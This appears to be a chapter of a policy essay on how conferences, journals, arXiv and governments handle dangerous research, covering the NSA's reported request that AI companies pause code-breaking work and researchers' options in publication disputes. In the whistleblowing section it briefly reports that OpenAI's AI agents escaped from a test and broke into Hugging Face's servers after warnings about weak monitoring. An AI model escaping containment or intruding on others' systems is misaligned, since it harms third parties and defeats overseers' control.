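In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label flagged papers publicly and lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This avoids directing readers to a dangerous paper, but it makes the quality of the reviews hard to judge. NeurIPS could publish yearly totals of rejections and required changes without identifying anyone.

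### How other conferences compare

ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members study language technology. It based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one, but also expects every paper to discuss its limitations and possible effects on society.

The two systems define a problem differently. NeurIPS lists areas of concern and a few prohibitions. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, reviewers consider whether the work carries an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Authors therefore don't have to answer for risks that everyone in the field already takes. But the baseline moves, as it does with marginal risk. Once many researchers publish a certain kind of attack, the next such paper may raise no concern.

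ACL publishes more about outcomes. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs describe 391 flagged papers, most of which they cleared themselves. They selected 75 for full review, but about 20 of these were withdrawn or were rejected by the conference for other reasons. Of the rest, one had no ethical issue, 24 had minor issues and 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting four. Having the chairs screen flagged papers first seems sensible, since Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that NeurIPS reviewers flagged in 2022.

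Computer-security conferences regularly publish papers describing attacks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares the 2026 rules of six of them. Only two ask about misuse, and neither does so for every paper. All six can reject a paper that breaks their ethics rules, and four encourage coordinated disclosure or require it in some cases.

### How a journal group handles dangerous manuscripts

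Journals have no conference date to meet, so they can negotiate with authors for months. They can also wait for outside advice, as *Science* and *Nature* did with the bird-flu papers.

Springer Nature publishes *Nature* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*, where the MegaSyn paper appeared. Its policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, covers much the same work as the category of that name used by the US biosecurity board, the NSABB. The publisher may consult experts and can require a separate peer review of the risk of misuse, but the publisher and its editors decide whether to publish. They decline a paper unless its benefit outweighs its risk, and they can correct, retract or remove one already published.

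A separate review is better for assessing hazards than an ethics flag, because it requires someone with the right expertise to weigh the danger directly. But it happens only if an editor or author notices that a manuscript needs it. Springer Nature does not appear to publish how many manuscripts it sends for such review or how many it declines, so outsiders can't tell how often the policy stops a paper.

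The best evidence of what journals do comes from individual cases. *Nature Machine Intelligence* asked the MegaSyn team for further cuts, and *Science* let Wittmann's team put sensitive data under restricted access. On 30 September 2025, the World Health Organization (WHO) met major publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare their methods, which include declarations by authors, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. Declarations take little effort, but authors can declare only the risks they have noticed.

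### Does venue review come too late?

Critics can fairly object that a paper may already be public when a venue reviews it. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before and during review. Suppose a team posts a working attack on arXiv on 1 May and submits it to NeurIPS 2026. When the ethics reviewers begin on 6 July, the attack has been public for 66 days. They can have it removed from the conference version, but arXiv treats posted papers as part of the permanent record and considers a removal request only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence.

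The objection is right for such a paper. Review can still help when authors wait before posting, as the MegaSyn and DNA-screening teams did, but those teams were already being careful. A venue has the least influence over a team that sees no danger and posts immediately.

NeurIPS could reject a paper if its author posted a preprint describing an unrepaired flaw without warning the system's owner, since this already breaks the NeurIPS code. Rejection would not make the attack secret again, but it might deter other authors. A conference could also ask authors who identify a serious hazard to post only a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper until an ethics reviewer has read it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) lists the growing use of preprint archives among the matters organisers should consider when writing their policies.

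### What arXiv screens for

Preprint servers could check a paper for possible harms before posting it, but arXiv's moderators mainly look at whether a submission is original, legal to post and suitable for a scientific archive. Anyone submitting a review article or position paper in computer science must now show that it has passed peer review, as The Decoder reported. Authors also risk a year's suspension for posting unchecked output from a language model, such as citations to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). A careful, accurate paper on a dangerous method would satisfy all these rules.

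On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. It announced the limit as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. The limit was a response to volume and does not keep out dangerous research, because a dangerous result can be posted in a single paper.

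Screening every submission for danger would take many reviewers. If arXiv flagged papers at the rate NeurIPS did in 2024, it would have to examine about 2,200 a month. If each paper had two reviewers and each reviewer took five papers, that would require roughly 880 people every month, more than NeurIPS used for this work in its whole 2025 conference. The real number might be much lower, since many arXiv papers are about subjects such as pure mathematics. A narrower screen, perhaps for working attacks and dangerous biology, would be more practical, though authors could still put a refused paper on their own websites.

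### Do the rules change what authors do earlier?

Defenders of venue review reply that its main effect comes before submission. Researchers who know that a conference will ask about misuse may choose a safer project, warn a company sooner or leave something out of the preprint. Some security conferences encourage this by offering advice to authors who are unsure about the ethics of their work, a measure recorded in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026).

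Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford launched similar reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. If so, the conference influenced decisions made much earlier in a project than its own, since Stanford reviews projects before releasing funding. But Luccioni and colleagues were praising a process they ran themselves. Microsoft had also had a research ethics programme since 2013, so NeurIPS could only have prompted later additions there.

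The flag rate is weaker evidence, because changes in the reviewers' form or instructions could explain its movements. The organisers took its fall from 4.4% in 2022 to 3.8% in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. By the same reasoning, its rise to 5.5% in 2024 would suggest that they were taking ethics less seriously.

In 2021, authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews, and all eight papers with conditions were eventually accepted. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) used reviews and interviews to examine what happens when authors resubmit work after reviewers raise an ethical concern. Authors frequently revised their papers, which is much easier than changing a project, but rarely gave these concerns as a reason to redirect the research. They also had little reason to redirect it, because new reviewers at the next conference might not raise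 the same concern.

This counts against the stronger claim that ethics flags steer research, but it doesn't rule out an effect on researchers who drop a dangerous idea after reading a conference's rules and never submit. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) notes that publications don't show the projects researchers abandoned on ethical grounds. Conferences could learn more by asking authors, anonymously and after the decision, whether the rules had changed their plans and at what stage.

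## When governments ask for research to be held back

A government can sometimes fine or imprison a person for publishing a paper, while conferences and preprint servers can refuse to carry it. American law rarely allows such punishment for research that the government neither paid for nor controls, so officials have usually asked for restraint instead. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's communications, reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption.

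### What American law allows

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. The directive covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not proprietary research, whose results a company keeps for itself. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency wants to control federally funded work at a university or laboratory for security reasons, it must classify the work. It can restrict unclassified work only as a statute provides.

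This directive gives little protection to a company that pays for its own mathematics and keeps it unpublished, but the government's other legal tools are also poorly suited to that mathematics.

| Legal tool | What it lets the government do | Effect on a company's unpublished mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Limit information to people with security clearances | None, unless the company does the work for the government or under its control |
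| Export controls | Require a licence to send listed technology abroad or share it with foreign staff | Uncertain for a theorem, more likely for software that carries out an attack |
| Invention secrecy order, under a 1951 law | Forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention | None, unless the company applies for a patent, and nobody can patent mathematics itself |
| Prior restraint | Get a court to forbid publication in advance | Possible in theory, but the Constitution sets a very high bar |

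Export controls give companies an incentive to publish research they might otherwise withhold for safety. The controls exempt technology that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, so a company that publishes a result is usually not covered. If it keeps the result secret, it may need a licence to discuss it with a Chinese citizen on its staff.

The presumption against prior restraint comes from the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Eight years later a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret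 from the moment anyone produces it. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Congress has passed no comparable law for code-breaking.

These protections apply to orders, so a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge in court. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private parties suppress speech, but it can be hard to tell a request from a threat when the company needs the government's goodwill for other things.

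### The NSA's first dispute with cryptographers

The NSA had almost no competition in cryptography until the mid-1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key, and academics soon took up the subject. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, that presenting such work at an international conference without a licence might break arms export rules, which then covered cryptography. Meyer wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later found that the NSA had not told him to. Still, on the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself that October while the students stood beside him.

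In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applicants. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and the other applicant had invented a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and officials lifted the orders within months. In a speech in January 1979, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued that unrestricted publication could damage national security, and invited academics to discuss the problem.

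The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system.

1. The NSA tells researchers what kinds of papers it would like to see.
2. An author sends it a manuscript before publication.
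3. The NSA reads the manuscript promptly and, if it objects, explains why as far as secrecy allows.
4. An author who disagrees can ask a committee of five for advice. The NSA's director chooses two members, and the president's science adviser chooses three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
5. The author decides whether to publish.

Davida dissented. He thought the NSA had not shown that academic papers did any harm, and that restraint would weaken the research that businesses needed to protect their data.

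Some authors did send their papers to the NSA, which seldom asked for changes. The best-known exception came in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

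The system faded without anyone formally ending it. Authors had no incentive to take part and faced no penalty for refusing. Cryptography had also become an international subject with its own conferences, so the NSA could see only part of the work by asking Americans. By the 1990s the government was more concerned about encryption products than research. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper Chip of 1993, a device that would have let the government hold spare keys to people's communications. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually gave up the plan.

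In 2026 the NSA's task was simpler in one respect, because it could approach three companies whose unreleased models were ahead of everyone else's instead of hundreds of professors. But Merkle's paper leaked from a single reviewer, and the AI companies also had to worry about foreign spies.

### The discoveries of 2026

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. An attacker can break RSA, a widely used method, by finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given, much larger number. A large quantum computer could solve this problem, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" standards based on other problems.

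VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks between the companies and the government took place in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

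On 30 November Anthropic published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind HAWK and several post-quantum standards. It had first shown the findings to outside cryptographers and the government. They had no practical use against existing systems, but they lowered the company's long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. The same day, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI was holding back related work, and that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break encryption. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds the reported reason, that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet".

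*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum methods, and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. Its guidance told the operators to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not describe any of these as broken.

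Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the warning in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies also called for a faster transition.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to a summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

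Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

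A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader rules (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that, under the proposals, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

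### Was the research paused?

| Account | What it reports about a pause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 3 December, summarised by Faisal | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | People familiar with the matter |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | No pause announced; the companies defend testing their models' code-breaking abilities | Their own statement |
| VandeHei, 6 December | The administration asked for a pause, but it is "unclear if all did" | A week of conversations in Washington and San Francisco |
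| Reuters, 6 December, in Geo News | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Two anonymous people; only one gave October as the start of Anthropic's pause |
| NSA, 8 December | It is "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" | A statement to the press |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The NSA denied slowing down technology in general, but it could still have asked for a pause in one kind of research. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not address whether it had made the request. The companies wrote that they test their models for these abilities, but they did not say they were doing so in December. The lattice papers don't disprove a pause at Anthropic since October, because the research could have been finished by then.

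The NSA probably did ask for a pause, and at least some of the companies probably stopped some of the work. The report about Mark Chen's instruction supports this for OpenAI. The evidence for Google is weaker, since it rests on the Reuters sources alone. Nobody has publicly described which research stopped. Halting the search for attacks would have very different effects from halting all cryptography research, including the design of safer methods.

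It's also unclear whether the companies could have refused. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the NSA's action a directive but notes that the agency's legal authority is unclear. Even if the law allows them to refuse, the companies have practical reasons to agree. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares its hidden scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects to need approval for its next model might not feel free to refuse a request about its mathematics.

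### The case for keeping the methods secret

The companies' decision not to publish their methods is easier to defend than a pause. Someone who could break the encryption now in use might read bank transfers or forge software updates. Unlike the DNA companies that Wittmann's team had to brief, defenders such as banks can switch to replacement standards that already exist without knowing exactly what is wrong with their old encryption.

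Even so, the announcement revealed to rivals that systems already in use have weaknesses to find. The NSA's list of methods to remove narrowed the search, though it may include some that the discoveries did not affect. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that on 7 December the New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of methods that protects many websites, as an area of concern. Within a week, a rival could therefore have learned a good deal about where to look without seeing any mathematics.

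How long the secret lasts depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries independently. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. One of the Reuters sources said that some people put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another commentator's estimate that Chinese models with downloadable weights would make the same discoveries after six to nine months, but expects it to take closer to twelve.

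If a rival needs twelve months from December 2026 to catch up, Anthropic and OpenAI should be ready about six months before then, as they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027. But an order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect keys in their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. If they took that long, a rival could exploit the weaknesses for at least two years. The NSA now wants the most sensitive networks to move sooner, but many private organisations have not started. Data that an adversary has already copied will stay exposed regardless.

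Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder, because outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, whether they extend to other methods, or whether the new standards avoid them, as the companies say. The companies could reduce this problem by letting a few independent experts examine the findings in confidence, as Anthropic did before it published the lattice papers.

### Arguments for and against a pause

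MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports restraint in disclosure but not in research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But researchers trust an encryption method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so slowing that work would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She also doubts that anyone can contain mathematics within a country or a few laboratories. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products and has an interest in keeping the field active. But her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the discovery of HAWK's flaw before anyone relied on it supports her argument.

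Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in their statement even though they were reportedly observing a pause. Citing it may have been a discreet way to object to the pause. This also makes it hard to separate the companies' support for her view from their wish to continue profitable research.

Officials worry most about theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes an NSA statement that foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people". On this view, it isn't enough for a company to keep its methods unpublished, because spies could still steal them. Not doing the research would avoid that risk.

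Mowshowitz identifies a weakness in this argument. Finding these attacks took little effort compared with building the models that found them, so a spy who stole a model could repeat the work, and the companies are still training better models. A pause protects against the theft of finished attacks but not of the models themselves. If security is the main concern, it would make sense to protect the models better at least as urgently.

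In a podcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a huge national security issue and argued that the government had "correctly" decided that it should choose who sees what and when. He also reasoned that people who design new encryption have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may work on older methods still in use, which makes it hard to separate safe research from dangerous research. Two days later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further and suggested reserving some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

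There is a good case for letting a government coordinate the companies, because a common request keeps any one of them from continuing just because the others might. The government also knows things the companies don't, such as which of its own systems would be hardest to replace. But that doesn't mean the NSA should decide alone. Altman's technical point can also count against a pause, since engineers who aren't allowed to look for attacks will find it harder to check the replacements.

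Critics reply that American restraint will not stop research abroad. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Castro, who writes for a technology-policy think tank, argues that limiting the search for flaws would leave American businesses and the government more exposed.

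A pause can't last, as its critics say, but it may not need to. Mowshowitz estimates that it would provide between a few months and a year or two, which would be valuable if organisations used the time to replace their encryption. During the pause, however, nobody would learn which other methods are weak, so people may replace the wrong systems first. The risk also grows with time, because after six months without research the companies would have little idea what a rival could already break.

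On this evidence, the best arrangement would be to let a small, well-protected group continue the search and to withhold the methods while people replace the affected systems. The NSA reportedly asked for something close to this when it allowed a dedicated team to do further work. How well this works depends largely on who is on the team and who decides what it may tell others.

### Who would get the first look?

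The NSA would have a conflict of interest if it were the first to read about new attacks. It protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so if it learned of a flaw before anyone else, it could keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, even if the flaw also put American communications at risk. The government has an internal process in which several agencies discuss whether to disclose a flaw, but most of the decisions are secret.

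Castro cites a case that explains why many cryptographers are suspicious of the NSA. The agency influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys, and documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 led people to conclude that it had done so to weaken the standard. NIST withdrew the method. This doesn't show that the NSA had a bad motive in 2026, when it publicly urged people to abandon vulnerable methods. An agency that wanted to exploit those methods would have had reason to keep quiet.

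The five tests for a company's safety reason also apply to the NSA's request. Officials have named a harm, though only in general terms. The agency has a stake in the outcome, and it has announced no end date, written record or route of appeal. The 1981 proposal did better because it gave authors a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority, and it let them publish if they still disagreed. A modern version could give security clearances to a few outside cryptographers and tie the end of each restriction to progress in replacing the affected method.

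A researcher who accepts a security clearance to continue existing work could give up much of the protection that private researchers have against prior restraint. Clearance holders sign an agreement to protect classified information, and some agreements require government review of later writing. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

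Researchers from other countries would be worse off. One person who spoke to Reuters said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and be forbidden to read it. Reuters notes that governments often require clearances for sensitive contract work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

### Limits on what customers may study

The restrictions had reached outside researchers by 8 December. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that Anthropic changed its usage policy to bar customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The accompanying filters apply even to customers whom Anthropic has vetted for security work. The company acknowledges that the filters may block harmless research, including the design of new encryption and parts of number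 theory. It says it does not intend to stop people from adding encryption to an app or finding bugs in cryptographic code.

Anthropic expects the filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, or about one in 17,000. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the filters could hinder research, because few Claude users are cryptographers. The filters could block a large share of the work in a small field and still affect almost none of the sessions.

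Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and academics go without. Some cryptographers might move abroad, and others might join AI companies and do what amounts to secret research. He fears that this could give the NSA the control over academic cryptography that it failed to get in earlier decades. The essay is advocacy by someone whose work the filters may obstruct, and its predictions are guesses. But he also reports that models have already refused ordinary requests from colleagues that they would have helped with weeks earlier.

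These filters affect research before there is a result to publish, because a professor who can't use the best available tool may never make the discovery. Anthropic could reduce this harm by letting academics apply for access and having an independent committee review their applications, much as IBBIS does for its restricted data.

### When the government silences its own testers

Six months earlier, the US government had been accused of withholding AI research by its own staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced AI models. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was tightening control over it. In a letter on 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) referred to reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

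The reported halt came a week after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. An agency can generally decide what its employees publish in its name, so it would not need a court's approval for such a halt. NSDD-189 offers some support for openness, but a president can change the policy.

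Ted Budd, a Republican senator, agreed that the NSA's expertise was important and that foreign theft was a real danger. But he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings help other researchers and inform businesses choosing a model. For example, CAISI had published serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

His argument is strong for most test results. A score showing that one model is better at hacking than another does little to help an attacker, since anyone can try the models. The exact prompts and the flaws a model found are more dangerous, and CAISI could withhold those while publishing the scores. Stopping all publication also removes one of the few sources of evidence outside the companies.

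### China's rule for software flaws

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their software and other network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw until the product's maker has provided a fix. They also may not share unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

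Part of this is ordinary coordinated disclosure. The two-day rule is different because the ministry often learns of the flaw before there is a fix. Microsoft warned in 2022 that the rule might let the Chinese government collect flaws to use as weapons. The NSA's proposed first look raises the same concern.

One advantage of China's rule over the American proposals as reported is that companies and researchers can read it, so they know what they have to report, when and to whom. The American companies were reportedly working under a request that neither they nor the NSA had confirmed, with no public statement of what it covered or when it would end.

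## What researchers can do when they disagree with a decision

Some researchers object to a publication decision because they think an employer or a government is suppressing a result people need, and others because they think colleagues are about to publish something dangerous. Both groups can take much the same steps, but someone trying to stop a dangerous paper has to act before it is public. They can also ask for a delay of a few weeks, which is easier to grant because it usually does the authors little harm.

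### From a written objection to publishing alone

The easiest step is to object in writing. If the researcher thinks a paper was wrongly held back, the objection should answer the reviewer's reason and offer a specific change, such as leaving out the working code. If the researcher thinks a paper is too dangerous to publish, it should name the harm and suggest how to reduce it. Sometimes the other side lacks a fact, such as that a company has already fixed the flaw. A dated objection is also useful evidence if the employer later fires the researcher and gives a reason other than the objection. Managers may come to see the researcher as difficult, however, and a detailed memo about a hazard can spread the dangerous information, so the researcher should leave out the method and send the memo to few people.

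A researcher can appeal internally, without breaching confidentiality, to someone who did not make the decision and can reverse it. That person may share the first reviewer's interests. A dangerous paper may also be published during the appeal, so the researcher should first ask for a hold. Senior people can also reject a warning. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

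Authors who remove their names from a paper avoid endorsing a text they no longer believe, but they lose the credit and their say over later drafts, and the paper can still be published without them. Many journals require every author to approve a submission, so a co-author who thinks a paper is dangerous can do more to stop it by withholding approval than by removing their name.

An outside expert can judge whether a hazard is real and how soon others would discover it, and consulting one also guards against the unilateralist's curse. Researchers can often ask a general question without revealing anything confidential. If they need to share details, they should first get written permission, because even a careful researcher's employer may disagree about what is confidential. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports on the 2024 dismissals of Leopold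 Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent three outside researchers a safety document for comment after removing what he considered sensitive, but OpenAI disagreed about what was confidential.

Researchers can report their concerns to an authority, such as a regulator, a funder or a state attorney general, that may be able to demand documents or stop a project. This works better for preventing a dangerous release than for getting a suppressed paper published, because few authorities can order a company to publish. The employer may retaliate, and legal protection depends on what the researcher reports and to whom.

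Researchers who resign can speak more independently. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for very advanced AI, left OpenAI in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that he objected to growing limits on what he could say in published research, and thought warnings about AI would be more convincing from outside the industry. But people who resign still have to keep the company's secrets, and they lose access to its data and influence over its next decision.

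Leaving can also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the year he told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on its staff trying to publish about the risks of advanced AI. He risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

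Researchers who publish without approval get the result out immediately, but they could be fired or sued. Doing so is easiest to justify when the finding embarrasses a company but doesn't help attackers. It may be safer for outsiders to repeat the work. For example, anyone with access to two public models can compare them without using a company's internal results. Researchers who are worried that a paper is dangerous can also act alone by warning the public, but the warning may lead attackers to the paper.

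### Timnit Gebru and Google

Gebru's dispute with Google in 2020 involved several of these steps within two weeks. She had written a paper with her Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from text on the web and produce fluent writing that can mislead readers. The paper criticised a technology that Google was building, so it was not an information hazard in any ordinary sense.

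1. In early October, the authors obtained internal approval and submitted the paper to a conference.
2. On 19 November, a Google vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors.
3. Gebru objected in writing and asked who had reviewed the paper and how. She offered to remove her name if Google answered and agreed to a better process. Otherwise, she would arrange a date to leave.
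4. Around 1 December, she emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's treatment of her and its record on diversity.
5. On 2 December, Google told her that it would not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation immediately. It also called parts of the email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

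Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions for staying. But she had proposed to discuss a leaving date, and Google decided she would leave immediately. Dean's criticism that the paper lacked references may have been fair, but authors can usually add missing references, so Google's demand for withdrawal looks out of proportion.

Google did not stop the paper, which appeared in March 2021. Bender did not work for the company, and Gebru no longer did. Mitchell was listed under the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and a note explained that some of the seven authors had removed their names because their employer required it. Readers rarely get this kind of information about a company's influence on a paper.

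Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff in December for how Gebru's departure had led some of them to doubt their place at the company. Google finished an internal inquiry in February 2021 but did not publish the findings. It promised new procedures for sensitive departures and linked senior managers' performance reviews partly to diversity goals. It also put Marian Croak, an engineering vice-president, in charge of its responsible-AI work. Reuters reported that month that managers had promised a clearer review of papers by mid-year, including a questionnaire to assess a project's risks. These changes could make refusals easier to predict, but Google announced no independent reviewer or right of appeal.

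Google also dismissed Mitchell that February, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google treated Gebru. Collecting evidence for a complaint can therefore give an employer a separate reason to dismiss a researcher, so researchers should first ask a lawyer what they may copy.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

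After the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. They came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at the company, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators wider access.

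About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. After the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the company called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

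OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

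The three researchers gave different accounts of what they had been accused of.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, explained only orally and without details | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and shared no company secrets |
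| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

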